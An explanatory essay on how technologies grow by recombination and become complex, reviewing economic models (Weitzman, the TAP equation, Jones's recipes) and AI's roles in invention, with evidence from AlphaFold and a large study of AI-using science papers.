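# Will AI amplify the growth and complexity of technology, and what would that mean for risk?

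## How technologies combine, grow and become complex

Technology is the stock of devices, methods and processes that people use for practical ends. Inventors usually create new technologies by combining existing ones, a process called recombination. Each new technology adds to the stock and makes more combinations possible, so growth can lead to further growth. Many individual technologies have also gained parts as they improved, and some have become very hard to understand and repair. Artificial intelligence (AI) is relevant to both growth and complexity because AI systems can now propose combinations, work inside finished products, and write and run software with little supervision.

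### New combinations

The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter gave the idea its classic form in *The Theory of Economic Development* (1934). He argued that to produce is to combine available materials and forces, and that economic development consists of combining them in new ways. He listed five cases: a new good, a new method of production, a new market, a new source of supply and a new organisation of an industry. He did not count small, continuous adjustments as development. However many mail coaches one adds, he wrote, "you will never get a railway thereby". Development did not need extra resources either, because new combinations usually take their resources from old ones. New firms usually introduce the new combinations; stage-coach owners, for example, generally did not build the railways.

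Schumpeter wrote about the firm and the business cycle. The economist W. Brian Arthur later made combination the centre of a theory of technology itself. Arthur (2009), in *Does Technology Evolve?*, used the laser printer as an example. In the early 1970s Gary Starkweather, at Xerox's Palo Alto research centre, wanted to replace line printers, which were in effect computer-driven typewriters and could not print images or type of different sizes. He combined three existing technologies, using a computer to steer a laser beam that painted the page onto the drum of a photocopier.

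A laser printer is an assembly made of smaller assemblies. At the top level, a computer turns the page into a pattern of dots, a laser with moving optics sweeps that pattern across a drum, and a copying unit transfers it to paper. The copying unit consists of the drum, a device that charges it, a supply of powdered ink, and a heated roller that melts the powder onto the sheet. At the lowest level, the drum's coating relies directly on a natural effect, holding electric charge in the dark and losing it where light falls.

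Such effects are the second half of Arthur's theory. Nobody could build a magnetic resonance scanner just by rearranging flint and obsidian. But people occasionally use existing instruments to capture a newly discovered phenomenon, such as the response of atomic nuclei to a magnetic field, and turn it into a new building block. Most new technologies never become parts of others, though a few, like the laser and the computer, become parts of many.

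The adjacent possible is everything that people could make in one step from what already exists. The laser printer, for example, entered it only when all three of its main parts were available. The adjacent possible is far too large to explore in full. A hundred components allow 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, nearly all of them useless. Invention therefore depends heavily on search, which means choosing combinations and testing them.

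### Why technologies gain parts

Arthur (2008), in *Technologies and Improvement*, asked why jet engines, which were simple at first, became complex. Users push a technology to perform better until some part of it reaches a physical limit. Engineers can then replace that part with a better one, or add a new assembly that works around the limit. Arthur calls the second response structural deepening.

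The compressor of a jet engine, which squeezes the incoming air, became more complex in several steps. Designers first replaced two or three compressor stages with a longer assembly. To make it work in varying conditions, they added guide vanes to regulate the incoming air, and a control system to sense the conditions and adjust the vanes. Highly compressed air could now surge backwards through the engine, so designers added valves to bleed it off, and the valves needed their own sensors and controls. Frank Whittle's 1936 prototype had a few hundred parts. By Arthur's count, a modern aircraft engine has more than 22,000 and delivers 40 to 50 times the power.

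Engineers add subsystems to improve performance, cope with changed circumstances, widen the range of tasks, and make the whole technology safer or more reliable. They add to each subsystem for the same reasons, so the additions branch. Arthur also described how this branching can end. As additions accumulate, each new one helps less, until eventually a simpler design based on a new principle starts the cycle again.

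*Innovation Complexity Tradeoff* (2025) presents an economic model in which an idea with more elements has a higher ceiling on its quality but also more points at which it can fail. In the model, a firm does not know before entering how well it will cope with those points of failure. As a rough illustration of how failures could add up, suppose that each part of an engine had one chance in 10,000 of failing on a given flight, and that any failure stopped the engine. An engine with 300 parts would fail on about 3% of flights, and one with 22,000 parts would fail on about 89%. Real engines fail far less often because manufacturers have improved the individual parts and because many of the added systems keep small faults from spreading.

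The number of parts in a system is a poor guide to how fragile or manageable it is. Technological complexity covers three things: how many distinct parts a system has, how strongly the parts depend on each other, and how hard the system is for people to understand and repair. One can rise while another falls. For example, an office that replaces its printer, copier and scanner with one combined machine has fewer parts, because the functions share a power supply and a control panel. But dependence has increased, because a power supply failure now stops all three functions. Repair could become easier or harder. The technician has one machine to learn instead of three, but a fault in the shared software may look like a printing problem one day and a scanning problem the next. Engineers call parts tightly coupled when a failure in one spreads to another before anyone can step in, and this can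 be common even in a system with few parts.

### Two brakes on growth

American productivity growth has been roughly stable or declining since the 1930s, despite an enormous increase in research. In simple equations of combinatorial growth, by contrast, technology grows faster and faster because every invention adds to the ingredients available for new ones. Economists have proposed two main explanations for this difference, which overlap.

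People who combine technologies must first learn what is already known, and the economist Benjamin Jones argues that each generation has more to learn. Inventors can respond by studying longer or by specialising more narrowly and working in teams, and both responses reduce what one person can do alone. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, tested this on American patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade, although this figure covers only inventors whose birth dates Jones could find in public records, who were not a random sample. Inventors working alone became less likely to switch fields between patents, which Jones interprets as a 6% rise in specialisation per decade. Patents that built on a deeper tree of earlier patents also had larger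 teams.

Jones illustrates this with the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but they needed Federico Faggin to turn the design into a working chip because neither knew how. *AI in Research & Development*, a talk Jones (2026) gave at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, describes more recent supporting evidence. Work on papers and patents shows that researchers have less impact the further they move from their previous subject, and that this penalty has grown since the 1970s.

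The other explanation concerns the ideas themselves. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (this Jones is Charles Jones of Stanford), split economic growth into the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. Since the 1930s, they found, American research effort had risen 23-fold and research productivity had fallen 41-fold. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. To keep it going took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found declines nearly everywhere they looked, at different speeds:

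| Field | Period | Yearly fall in research productivity | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy as a whole | 1930–2015 | 5.3% | 13 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 10 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | 3.5% | 20 |
| Heart disease, per clinical trial | 1968–2011 | 7.2% | 10 |

On these figures, the United States must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep growing at the same rate. Research productivity fell faster for chips than for most other cases, but chips also made the most progress relative to that decline. Chip density grew by 35% a year while research productivity fell by 7%, whereas in the whole economy productivity grew by about 1.5% a year and research productivity fell by about 5%. Bloom and colleagues suggest that chips attracted so much research because information technology is a general-purpose technology, one that most of the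 economy uses and that leads to further inventions, as electricity did.

Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a given percentage gain in productivity, and they say a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Most of the 41-fold fall reflects the rise in research effort; the slowdown in productivity growth accounts for less than a factor of two. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, counted patents instead, following all US firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research spending have gone up, and firms that patent more still see their labour productivity grow faster, at a fairly steady rate. The growth that remains after allowing for patents has declined. Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, since a firm can file more of them on smaller advances, so this finding does not overturn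 the earlier one. But it suggests that the cause of the slowdown may lie in what happens after the invention. An essay in Asterisk magazine, *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

The disagreement affects how much growth to expect from AI. If growth is limited mainly by a shortage of discoveries, AI that makes discoveries should raise it. If the main obstacle is getting inventions into use, even many more AI-generated ideas would face the same barriers, as the think tank Economic Innovation Group expects in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*.

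### Where AI enters

AI comes into this process in three roles, and their effects differ enough that it is worth keeping them apart.

As a search tool, AI helps people decide which combinations to try. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, describe it as enhanced search over possible combinations, with human judgment still involved. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, was trained on known stable materials and then proposed about ten times as many new ones. In principle, a language model trained on text from every field could also directly ease the burden of knowledge. Jones is more cautious about the total effect. Somebody still has to make and test the materials, and if experiments stay slow they become a weak link, a necessary task that limits everything else because it improves slowly.

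Better search does not necessarily produce bolder inventions. In the model in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), AI makes it easier for firms to combine distant fields but also helps their rivals, so each invention earns money for a shorter time before the next one displaces it. Under certain conditions, firms first try more radical combinations as they automate research, then return to safer ones past some point. This result is theoretical, but it shows that the direction of search depends on incentives as well as ability.

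AI can also be a component of other systems, as when a car maker uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians or a company uses a language model to run its help desk. This adds a part to the system, often one whose errors are difficult to spot. Jones points out that 98% is an excellent mark in an exam, which averages its answers, but a rocket with 2% of its systems broken does not fly. Whether an AI component's errors are tolerable depends largely on what relies on its output.

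In its third role, AI acts as an agent that builds and operates systems itself. The most developed kind is the coding agent, which plans, writes, runs and corrects code over many steps. Software suits agents because nearly every stage of development takes place inside a computer. *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026) contrasts software with drugs and chips, where testing requires physical processes. A coding agent can go from idea to test and back thousands of times without a physical experiment.

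These agents have improved quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, grades software tasks by how long they take a human expert. According to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the best model at the start of 2026 succeeded about half the time on tasks of around five hours, and a successor released ten weeks later did so on tasks of around twelve hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. The margin was so wide because the models could already do nearly all the tasks in the test. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that abilities relevant to AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure. Progress has been uneven, and strongest in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the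 answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Three positions and how to test them

Some people think AI speeds up recombination. It reads more widely than any specialist and makes each trial cheaper, which loosens the first brake and perhaps the second. They expect more new technologies per year, and possibly explosive growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last.

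Others expect AI to reduce complexity. An agent that can read a whole system could remove duplicate parts, replace a design cluttered with additions with a cleaner one, or explain an old machine to the person repairing it. Arthur's account gives some reason for doubt, because engineers may add more when additions are easy to make. But his account also allows for a fresh start when a technology is rebuilt around a new principle.

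On the remaining view, AI continues an old process as the latest in a line of tools that have changed how people invent. In *The Universe Learning Itself*, Singh, Rushikesh and colleagues (2025) trace that process back to the Big Bang, though they offer this as a way of reading history and don't claim it can predict anything. AI could speed up recombination and still fit this view, as long as the acceleration resembled earlier ones. A lasting break from the earlier pace of growth would count against it.

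Four questions help to tell these positions apart in any particular case:

1. Does the rate of new combinations rise? Proposals are cheap, so the figure to watch is how many survive testing and come into use.
2. Which kind of complexity changes? A project can shed parts while the remaining ones come to depend on each other more.
3. Does the capacity to check and repair keep up? If AI produces designs faster than people or other machines can verify them, unexamined work accumulates.
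4. What happens to possible harm? A new technology may create a danger or remove one, and tighter connections can carry a local failure much further than before.

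## Mathematical models of combinatorial growth

Economists and complexity researchers have modeled recombination in several ways, and their models predict different long-run outcomes. In Martin Weitzman's 1998 model, people soon have more possible combinations than they have the resources to develop. In the TAP equation, named after the theory of the adjacent possible, the stock of technologies barely grows for a long time and then explodes. In Charles Jones's 2023 model, an exploding number of combinations produces only steady growth, because better ideas become rarer about as fast as the combinations multiply. AI that made search easier would have a different effect in each model.

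### Weitzman's limit on processing ideas

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, modelled new ideas as crosses between old ones, much as an agricultural research station crosses existing plant varieties. Each success joins the stock available for further crosses. Weitzman's example was Edison, who tried thousands of materials before finding a light bulb filament that worked. Once the bulb existed, people could combine it with other things to make desk lamps and headlights.

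The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through the arithmetic with invented numbers. A stock of 100 ideas allows 4,950 pairs. If researchers test them all and 1% work, they gain 49 ideas. The larger stock allows 6,076 new pairs, which yield about 61 more ideas. For several rounds this looks like ordinary exponential growth, but there are 1.6 million untested pairs by the fifth round and 153 million by the sixth.

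Now suppose that each test costs $1 million. The entire American output of 2020, about $21 trillion, would pay for 21 million tests. The fifth round would cost less than a tenth of that output, but the sixth would cost more than seven times as much as the entire output. From then on, growth depends on how much people spend on development and how many successes result, not on the number of possible combinations. If each new technology earns enough to fund a fixed number of successors, the economy grows at a steady exponential rate. Weitzman concluded that the ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones ultimately limits growth, since people will have plenty of potential ideas.

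If AI cut the cost of a test to $1,000, the same economy could pay for 21 billion tests, easily enough for the sixth round. But that round would produce about 1.5 million new ideas, which could form more than a trillion pairs. A thousandfold fall in cost would therefore buy only one more round of explosive growth before money ran short again. Growth after that would be faster than before if each success still earned a reasonable income, but that is doubtful with so many more successes.

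Much also depends on which part of the cost AI reduces. If choosing candidates makes up 20% of the cost and building and testing them the other 80%, making the choice free allows only 25% more tests. AI could help more by choosing better candidates. If it raised the success rate from 1% to 10%, the same budget would produce ten times as many new technologies. The effect also depends on whether AI brings a single improvement or a continuing series of them. In Weitzman's model, growth can keep accelerating if combining ideas keeps getting easier, and can stop altogether if combining them keeps getting harder.

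### The TAP equation

The adjacent possible is an idea of the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who with three colleagues turned it into an equation in 2018. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023), in *The TAP equation*, studied it in this form:

M(t+1) = M(t) × (1 − μ) + Σ αᵢ × C(M(t), i), summed from i = 2 to i = M(t)

- M(t) is the number of different items in existence at step t.
- μ is the share of items that disappear at each step, as carriages and harness shops did after the arrival of the car.
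- C(M(t), i) is the number of ways to choose i items from the stock.
- αᵢ is the share of those choices that produce something new. It is usually smaller for larger sets, because joining many things is harder than joining two.

The sum covers pairs, triples and so on, up to the set that contains everything.

In the simplest case, every combination works and nothing disappears. Two items make one pair, so the stock of items rises to three. Three items make three pairs and one triple, so it rises to seven. The sequence runs 2, 3, 7, 127, about 10³⁸ and then about 2 to the power of 10³⁸. This method counts some combinations again at each step. Without the repeats, the sequence still grows very fast, running 2, 3, 6, 59 and then about 6 × 10¹⁷.

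When few combinations work, growth starts with a long plateau. Adding one item at least doubles the number of possible combinations, because the new item can replace an old one in any combination that was already possible. Each wait for a new item is therefore at most half as long as the one before, so all the waits together last no more than twice as long as the first. Most of the time passes while people are finding the first few additions.

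Cortês and colleagues calculated the time to take-off, assuming that no items go extinct and that sets of every size have the same success rate. Take-off here means passing ten billion items, and the starting position counts as the first step.

| Starting items | Share of combinations that work | Steps to take-off |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 85 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 7,800 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 4 |
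| 10 | 0.0001 | 20 |

If AI makes search more productive, αᵢ rises. With two initial items, a hundredfold rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 brings take-off forward from step 7,800 to step 85, though growth still follows a plateau and then an explosion. With ten initial items, the same rise brings take-off forward by only 16 steps. The size of the stock matters much more than the efficiency of search, so an economy with very many technologies should take off soon with or without AI, unless successful combinations are extremely rare.

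Making large combinations harder also delays take-off but does not prevent it. Starting from two items, take-off comes after 18 steps if each extra component divides the chance of success by 10, and after 1,392 steps if each one divides it by 1,000.

Explosive growth can also occur when items appear and disappear at random. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman, 2019) proves that the stock of items in its model eventually either explodes or dies out. In one example with ten starting items and no extinction, the explosion took about 242 units of time on average, with a standard deviation of about 12. Without extinction, doubling the overall probability of success exactly halves the expected time to the explosion.

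### Extinction and control

With two starting items and a success rate of 1%, the threshold between explosion and extinction is a loss of 0.5% of items per step. At a loss of 1%, the stock dies out. Losses below the threshold only delay take-off. A loss of 0.1% moves it from step 85 to step 94, and a loss of 0.4999%, just below the threshold, moves it to step 686.

This would make the process very difficult to control. A government that wanted a stable stock could in principle retire technologies at the threshold rate. But if the stock grew from two items to three, the rate needed for balance would rise from 0.5% to 1.3%. With ten items no rate would be high enough, because each step would create more new items than the whole stock. Control is easiest early in the plateau, when there is the least evidence that anyone will need it. Abigail Devereaux, an economist who helped write the original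 equation, studied this problem in 2021, and Cortês and colleagues cite that work as showing how difficult it is to control such an instability through economic policy.

The difficulty comes from the TAP equation, which does not include a budget. In Weitzman's model, once money becomes the limit, growth responds gradually to research spending, which governments already influence. Cortês and colleagues suggest adding a term to the TAP equation for the limited number of inventors, to see whether it would moderate the explosion, but leave that for later work.

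They also studied a version with two speeds of change. People often improve a single item without combining it with anything else, as when a toy maker fixes a fault in last year's model. If such improvements are common and true combinations are rare, steady exponential growth replaces the plateau. In their example, the stock grows by 1% per step, while only one combination in a million works. Growth stays almost perfectly exponential until about step 210, when the stock has reached roughly 17 items, and then it explodes, with essentially no warning in the earlier part of the curve. A hundredfold improvement in combining would move the explosion to about step 160, by the same rule of thumb that gives step 210.

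If the real economy worked like this, a century of steady growth would neither rule out a sudden take-off nor be evidence for one, since economies that never take off can also grow steadily.

### The fit to history

Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, used the equation to explain the Industrial Revolution. Average world income stayed between about 450 and 700 dollars a year at 1990 prices for most of recorded history, but was over 7,600 by 2008. In their model, the number of kinds of goods represents technology, and combines with capital and population to determine output. Starting in AD 1 with 50 or 88 kinds of goods and a success probability of about 0.0006, the model produced a curve resembling estimated world output up to 2015. They concluded that a take-off was bound to happen somewhere, and that it happened in England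 largely by accident. Koppl, Cazzolla Gatti and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Technology*, claimed that the model also explained citations among American patents filed between 1835 and 2010, and the growing complexity of tools.

Matching the curve is weaker evidence for a model than it seems, because other models can match it too. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (Korotayev and Malkov, 2012) accounted for more than 99% of the variation in world economic and population growth from AD 1 to 1973 with a different and extremely simple model. A model that fits past data well can also soon stop fitting. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues estimated that world population was on course to become infinite in 2026, but population growth began to slow within about a decade. Koppl and colleagues themselves cite this case as a reason for caution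 about predicting a technological singularity.

The economist Arthur Diamond thinks the fit comes mainly from the choice of parameters. In *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps* (2026), he asks what evidence there is, apart from the fit itself, that about six in every 10,000 plausible combinations succeed. He also objects that the model allows no more than four goods in any combination, when even a pencil needs wood, paint, graphite, brass and an eraser. Without that limit, the same success rates would produce an almost immediate explosion, because fifty goods can form about a quadrillion sets of any size but only about 250,000 sets of up to four.

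The pencil example is less damaging than Diamond suggests, because manufacturers can join wood and graphite first and then add the rest. A limit of four parts at each stage therefore still allows products with thousands of parts. The objection to the choice of parameters is harder to answer, because nobody has measured the success rates independently.

Diamond's larger complaint is that fixed probabilities leave no role for institutions or entrepreneurs. Koppl and colleagues had already answered a similar objection in their 2018 paper. They accepted that rulers who seize inventors' property make success less likely, but noted that even a very low probability eventually leads to take-off. That is correct within the equation, as long as the probability stays above zero. But a low probability can delay take-off for a long time, as the difference between 85 steps and 7,800 shows, and that delay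 matters a great deal to the people living through it.

The geographic distribution of innovation gives Diamond some support. In *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026) used Wikipedia articles to compile a record of innovations throughout history. They found that for much of history one continent or a few countries produced over half of the world's innovations, and that innovation was far more concentrated than population or output. Recombination could cause some concentration even without differences in institutions, because a region with more technologies to combine would produce new ones faster. But innovation per person also varies widely among advanced economies, which have access to much the same technologies. This suggests that local conditions affect how well people use the technologies they have.

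The equation fits the period since the take-off worst. It implies that growth should keep accelerating, but American productivity growth has not done so. Koppl and his co-authors take the approach to infinity to mean that the model stops applying and some other regime must begin, while Diamond considers it a false prediction. Either way, the equation is a poor guide to AI's effect on a modern economy unless it includes whatever has held growth down for the past century.

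### Whether counting measures value

In the TAP equation, penicillin and a slightly different toothbrush each add one to the stock of goods. Koppl and colleagues count only goods that add value, reasoning that people will not normally spend resources making something worth less than what it displaces. This excludes useless combinations, but a good that is barely worth making still counts as much as a vaccine.

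Variety and usefulness can even move in opposite directions. Diamond gives the example of the iPhone, which replaced his phone, music player and camera, so that he carried fewer kinds of device but could do more with them. The assembly line greatly raised the output of identical Model Ts without adding to the variety of cars on sale. A count of products would miss much of AI's benefit if AI mostly improved existing processes, and would exaggerate the benefit if AI helped firms to sell thousands of near-duplicates.

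Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, measured combinations directly in the drug industry, where the parts are easy to identify. Most drugs are small molecules built from functional groups, clusters of atoms that give a molecule its properties. Among anti-allergic drugs patented from 1990 to 2010, 79% combined known groups in a new way and 13% introduced a group that no earlier drug in the set had used. In a growth model fitted to these data, an industry without recombination at first grew at a fifth of the usual rate and eventually stopped growing because new groups became harder to find.

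So recombination can be measured and, at least in this area of medicine, is important. But its products differ in value, which a simple count would not show. Among drugs that entered clinical trials, those with new functional groups produced a larger stock market response when their makers patented them, and later patents cited them more.

### Jones and the quality of the best idea

Charles Jones, who also worked on the study of falling research productivity, models the quality of combinations rather than their quantity in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023). Existing ideas are ingredients, and each combination of them is a recipe. Each ingredient is either in a recipe or not, so ten ingredients allow 1,024 recipes and each further ingredient doubles the number. Most recipes are bad. The economist George Akerlof reportedly said of such calculations that most combinations must be "like chicken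 ice cream". But people can ignore all except the best recipe for each purpose.

How much the best recipe improves with more testing depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly recipes become rarer as quality rises. Outstanding recipes are extremely rare if the tail is thin, as in an exponential distribution, but uncommon and much easier to find if it is heavy, as in a Pareto distribution. The table compares an exponential distribution with a Pareto distribution of exponent 3. Quality is given in multiples of the average for the exponential and of the minimum for the Pareto.

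| | Thin tail (exponential) | Heavy tail (Pareto, exponent 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a recipe exceeds 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that a recipe exceeds 20 | 1 in 485 million | 1 in 8,000 |
| Effect of testing 1,000 times more recipes | adds about 6.9 to the best | multiplies the best by 10 |

The last row follows from a general rule: after K tests, the chance that the next recipe beats the best so far is roughly 1 in K. With the exponential tail, the chance of exceeding quality z is e⁻ᶻ, which equals 1/K when z is ln K, so the best recipe's quality is about ln K. Testing 1,000 times more recipes therefore raises the best quality by ln 1,000, or about 6.9 times the average quality. Ten new ingredients would have about the same effect, because they multiply the number of recipes by 1,024. With the Pareto tail, the chance is z⁻³, so the best quality is about the cube root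 of K, and testing 1,000 times more recipes multiplies it by 10.

If the distribution of recipe values has a thin tail, the same proportional increase in search improves the best recipe by a smaller percentage as the number of ingredients grows. With 100 ingredients, the best recipe is about 69 times the average, and testing a thousand times as many recipes improves it by 10%. With 1,000 ingredients, the best is about 693 times the average, and the same increase in testing improves it by 1%.

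Steady exponential growth is still possible in Jones's model because the number of recipes grows so fast. The logarithm of 2ᴺ is proportional to N, so the quality of the best recipe rises in proportion to the number of ingredients. If researchers add 2% more ingredients a year, productivity grows by about 2% a year.

In the full model, the rate at which researchers add ingredients depends on their number and efficiency. Long-run growth depends on how fast the number of researchers rises and on whether each discovery makes the next one easier or harder, but not on how efficient researchers are. In the simplest case, if AI doubled every researcher's efficiency once, productivity would eventually be twice what it would otherwise have been. Growth would speed up temporarily and then return to its old rate. To keep growth higher, the research workforce would have to expand faster, and AI systems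 that did research themselves might have that effect.

Other tails give different results. If quality follows a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of quality is normally distributed, growth from combinatorial search keeps accelerating. A Pareto tail also makes growth explosive. A normal distribution, which has a somewhat thinner tail than the exponential, still gives steady exponential growth, but at half the rate. With a far thinner tail, such as that of the Gompertz distribution, productivity grows only linearly. A forecast of explosive growth from recombination therefore depends heavily on the shape of a distribution that nobody can observe directly.

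Patents offer some indirect evidence on whether the value of new ideas has a heavy or a thin tail. A constant flow of valuable ideas can sustain growth if the tail is heavy, because a typical new record is a large proportional improvement, but the flow has to keep rising if the tail is thin, because each record is only slightly better than the last. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits the heavy tail. By 2019 the patent office was granting 390,000 a year, about half of them to foreigners. Breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier ones and resemble later ones, increased more than twentyfold over a century, though their number was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980. Academic publications have grown by 3% to 4% a year since 1970. Jones thinks this growth favours the thin tail, though he grants that changes in patent law make the patent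 series hard to compare over time.

The model's most questionable assumption is that researchers who evaluate a new ingredient learn the quality of every recipe it makes possible. Just 266 ingredients allow about 10⁸⁰ recipes, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, so neither people nor computers could test them one at a time. Jones replies that people can dismiss bad recipes at a glance, as chess grandmasters ignore most possible moves. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that this conflicts with Weitzman. If every test cost money, the number of tests could grow only exponentially, and progress would slow if the distribution of recipe quality had a thin tail.

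The essay also describes an earlier model by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl in which researchers gradually lose the ability to sort through a growing stock of ideas. In this model, AI can help for a while but probably not forever. AI could therefore be very valuable to research without raising the growth rate above what people are used to, because much of its contribution would be to prevent a slowdown.

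## AlphaFold and the breadth of AI-assisted science

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is one of the clearest cases of AI making a step in scientific research easier. After DeepMind released its predictions in 2021, biologists shifted some of their attention to proteins they had neglected. Across the natural sciences, however, papers that use AI cover a slightly narrower range of topics than papers that do not. These findings are compatible because they rest on different measures and mostly concern different kinds of AI. Economic models also show why making such steps easier might broaden research in some conditions and narrow it in others. In drug discovery, AlphaFold's effect has so far been hard to detect, probably because a protein's shape is only one of many things developers need to know.

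### What AlphaFold does

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape affects what the protein does and which drugs can bind to it. Scientists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but until recently they needed an experiment to find the shape. Most often they grow the protein into a crystal, fire x-rays at it and work backwards from the resulting pattern. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, estimate that this costs $100,000 or more per protein and takes months to years. Since the 1970s, researchers have found around 130,000 distinct structures by experiment, while databases hold the sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins.

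No computer can find a protein's shape by trying every possibility. A protein of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes, and checking ten trillion of them a second would take far longer than the age of the universe. AlphaFold narrows the search by comparing related proteins from many organisms. If two amino acids far apart on the chain tend to change together during evolution, they are probably close together in the folded protein.

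Every two years, researchers hold a competition that tests methods for predicting protein structures against structures that experimenters have found but not yet published. Up to 2016, the winners' average score rarely passed 40 out of 100. AlphaFold's first version scored nearly 60 in 2018, and its second scored nearly 90 in 2020, about the level that the assessors treat as equal to an experimental result. DeepMind put 365,000 of AlphaFold's predicted structures online for free in July 2021, and more than 200 million a year later.

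The predictions replace only part of the experimental work. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predictions with experiments, in which roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed with very high confidence were clearly in the wrong position. AlphaFold also tends to give a protein's default shape, while a biologist may need its shape when it is bound to a drug molecule or embedded in a cell membrane. A protein's shape also does not show what the protein does in the body, or whether blocking it would help a patient.

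### More research on neglected proteins

AlphaFold does not appear to have simply replaced experiments. Hill and Stein followed 61,638 experimental structures that researchers deposited in a public archive between 2017 and early 2024, and found no fall in deposits after 2021. Over 60% of the deposits near the end of that period used data collected after AlphaFold's release, so researchers were still starting new projects.

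Researchers had begun to use AlphaFold in their x-ray experiments. Working out a protein's structure from its x-ray pattern is much easier with a similar structure as a starting point, a method called molecular replacement. Before AlphaFold, researchers used this method about 40 percentage points less often for proteins with no close relative among the known structures than for proteins with one. By early 2024 the gap was under 10 points, and AlphaFold was supplying over half of the starting structures for proteins without a close relative. This is a simple form of recombination, in which a prediction becomes an ingredient of the next discovery. It also makes the work more dependent on a single system, although researchers can still use the x-ray data to catch its errors.

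To measure the effect on other research, Hill and Stein compared two groups of proteins. About 44,000 had an experimental structure before July 2021, so AlphaFold's predictions added little new information about them. About 503,000 had none, so the predictions added a great deal. Using a database in which trained biologists link papers to proteins, they counted the papers about each protein from 2017 to 2024, leaving out those that reported structures.

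In the four years before the release, a solved protein had about nine times as many papers as an unsolved one, so Hill and Stein compared growth rates rather than numbers of papers. Before 2021, the two groups had followed similar trends. After the release, research on the unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to the solved ones, depending on how one counts papers that cover several proteins. By 2024, the difference was 35% to 40%.

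AlphaFold is the most likely cause. By 2024, papers about previously unsolved proteins were citing the main AlphaFold papers about 50% more often than papers about solved proteins were. In one case, the biochemist Andrea Pauli and colleagues had found a protein on zebrafish eggs, called Bouncer, that fertilisation requires, but they did not know how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of another protein, Tmem81, which had no known role in reproduction. This led them to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins together recognise Bouncer, and they confirmed it by experiment.

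These estimates are relative, so they do not show that total research grew. In the estimate that gives 16%, yearly papers per protein fell by 39% for solved proteins and by 29% for unsolved ones from 2022 on. Part of that fall is probably due to the time curators take to add new papers. If each paper counts once, split evenly among the proteins it covers, the estimates imply that unsolved proteins' share of papers rose from about 45% to about 50%. That is a considerable but not transformative shift for a large field in three years.

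### Narrower topics in papers that use AI

A much larger study, published in *Nature* in 2026, reached a less encouraging conclusion. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology.

Hao and colleagues trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI from their titles and abstracts. They first trained it on papers from eight AI journals and conferences, then used it to find other outlets that mainly published AI work and trained it again on those. To check the model, experts labelled 1,320 papers, with three experts for each paper. Measured against the experts' majority verdicts, the model scored 0.875 out of 1, where false alarms and missed papers both lower the score.

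The model identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total. Many used older statistical methods, such as support vector machines, rather than anything like today's language models. Scientists who used AI without mentioning it in a title or abstract counted as non-users.

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as other scientists and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI also became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

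Differences between the scientists, rather than AI, could explain part of the gap in output. Hao and colleagues could identify AI users only by their AI papers, and people who write more papers have more chances to write one that uses AI. Suppose AI had no effect on output and 0.75% of papers, chosen at random, used it. A scientist with 10 papers would have a 7% chance of counting as an AI user, and one with 100 papers would have a 53% chance. Well-funded laboratories with large data sets might also publish more and adopt AI sooner. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, which should remove some of these differences, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

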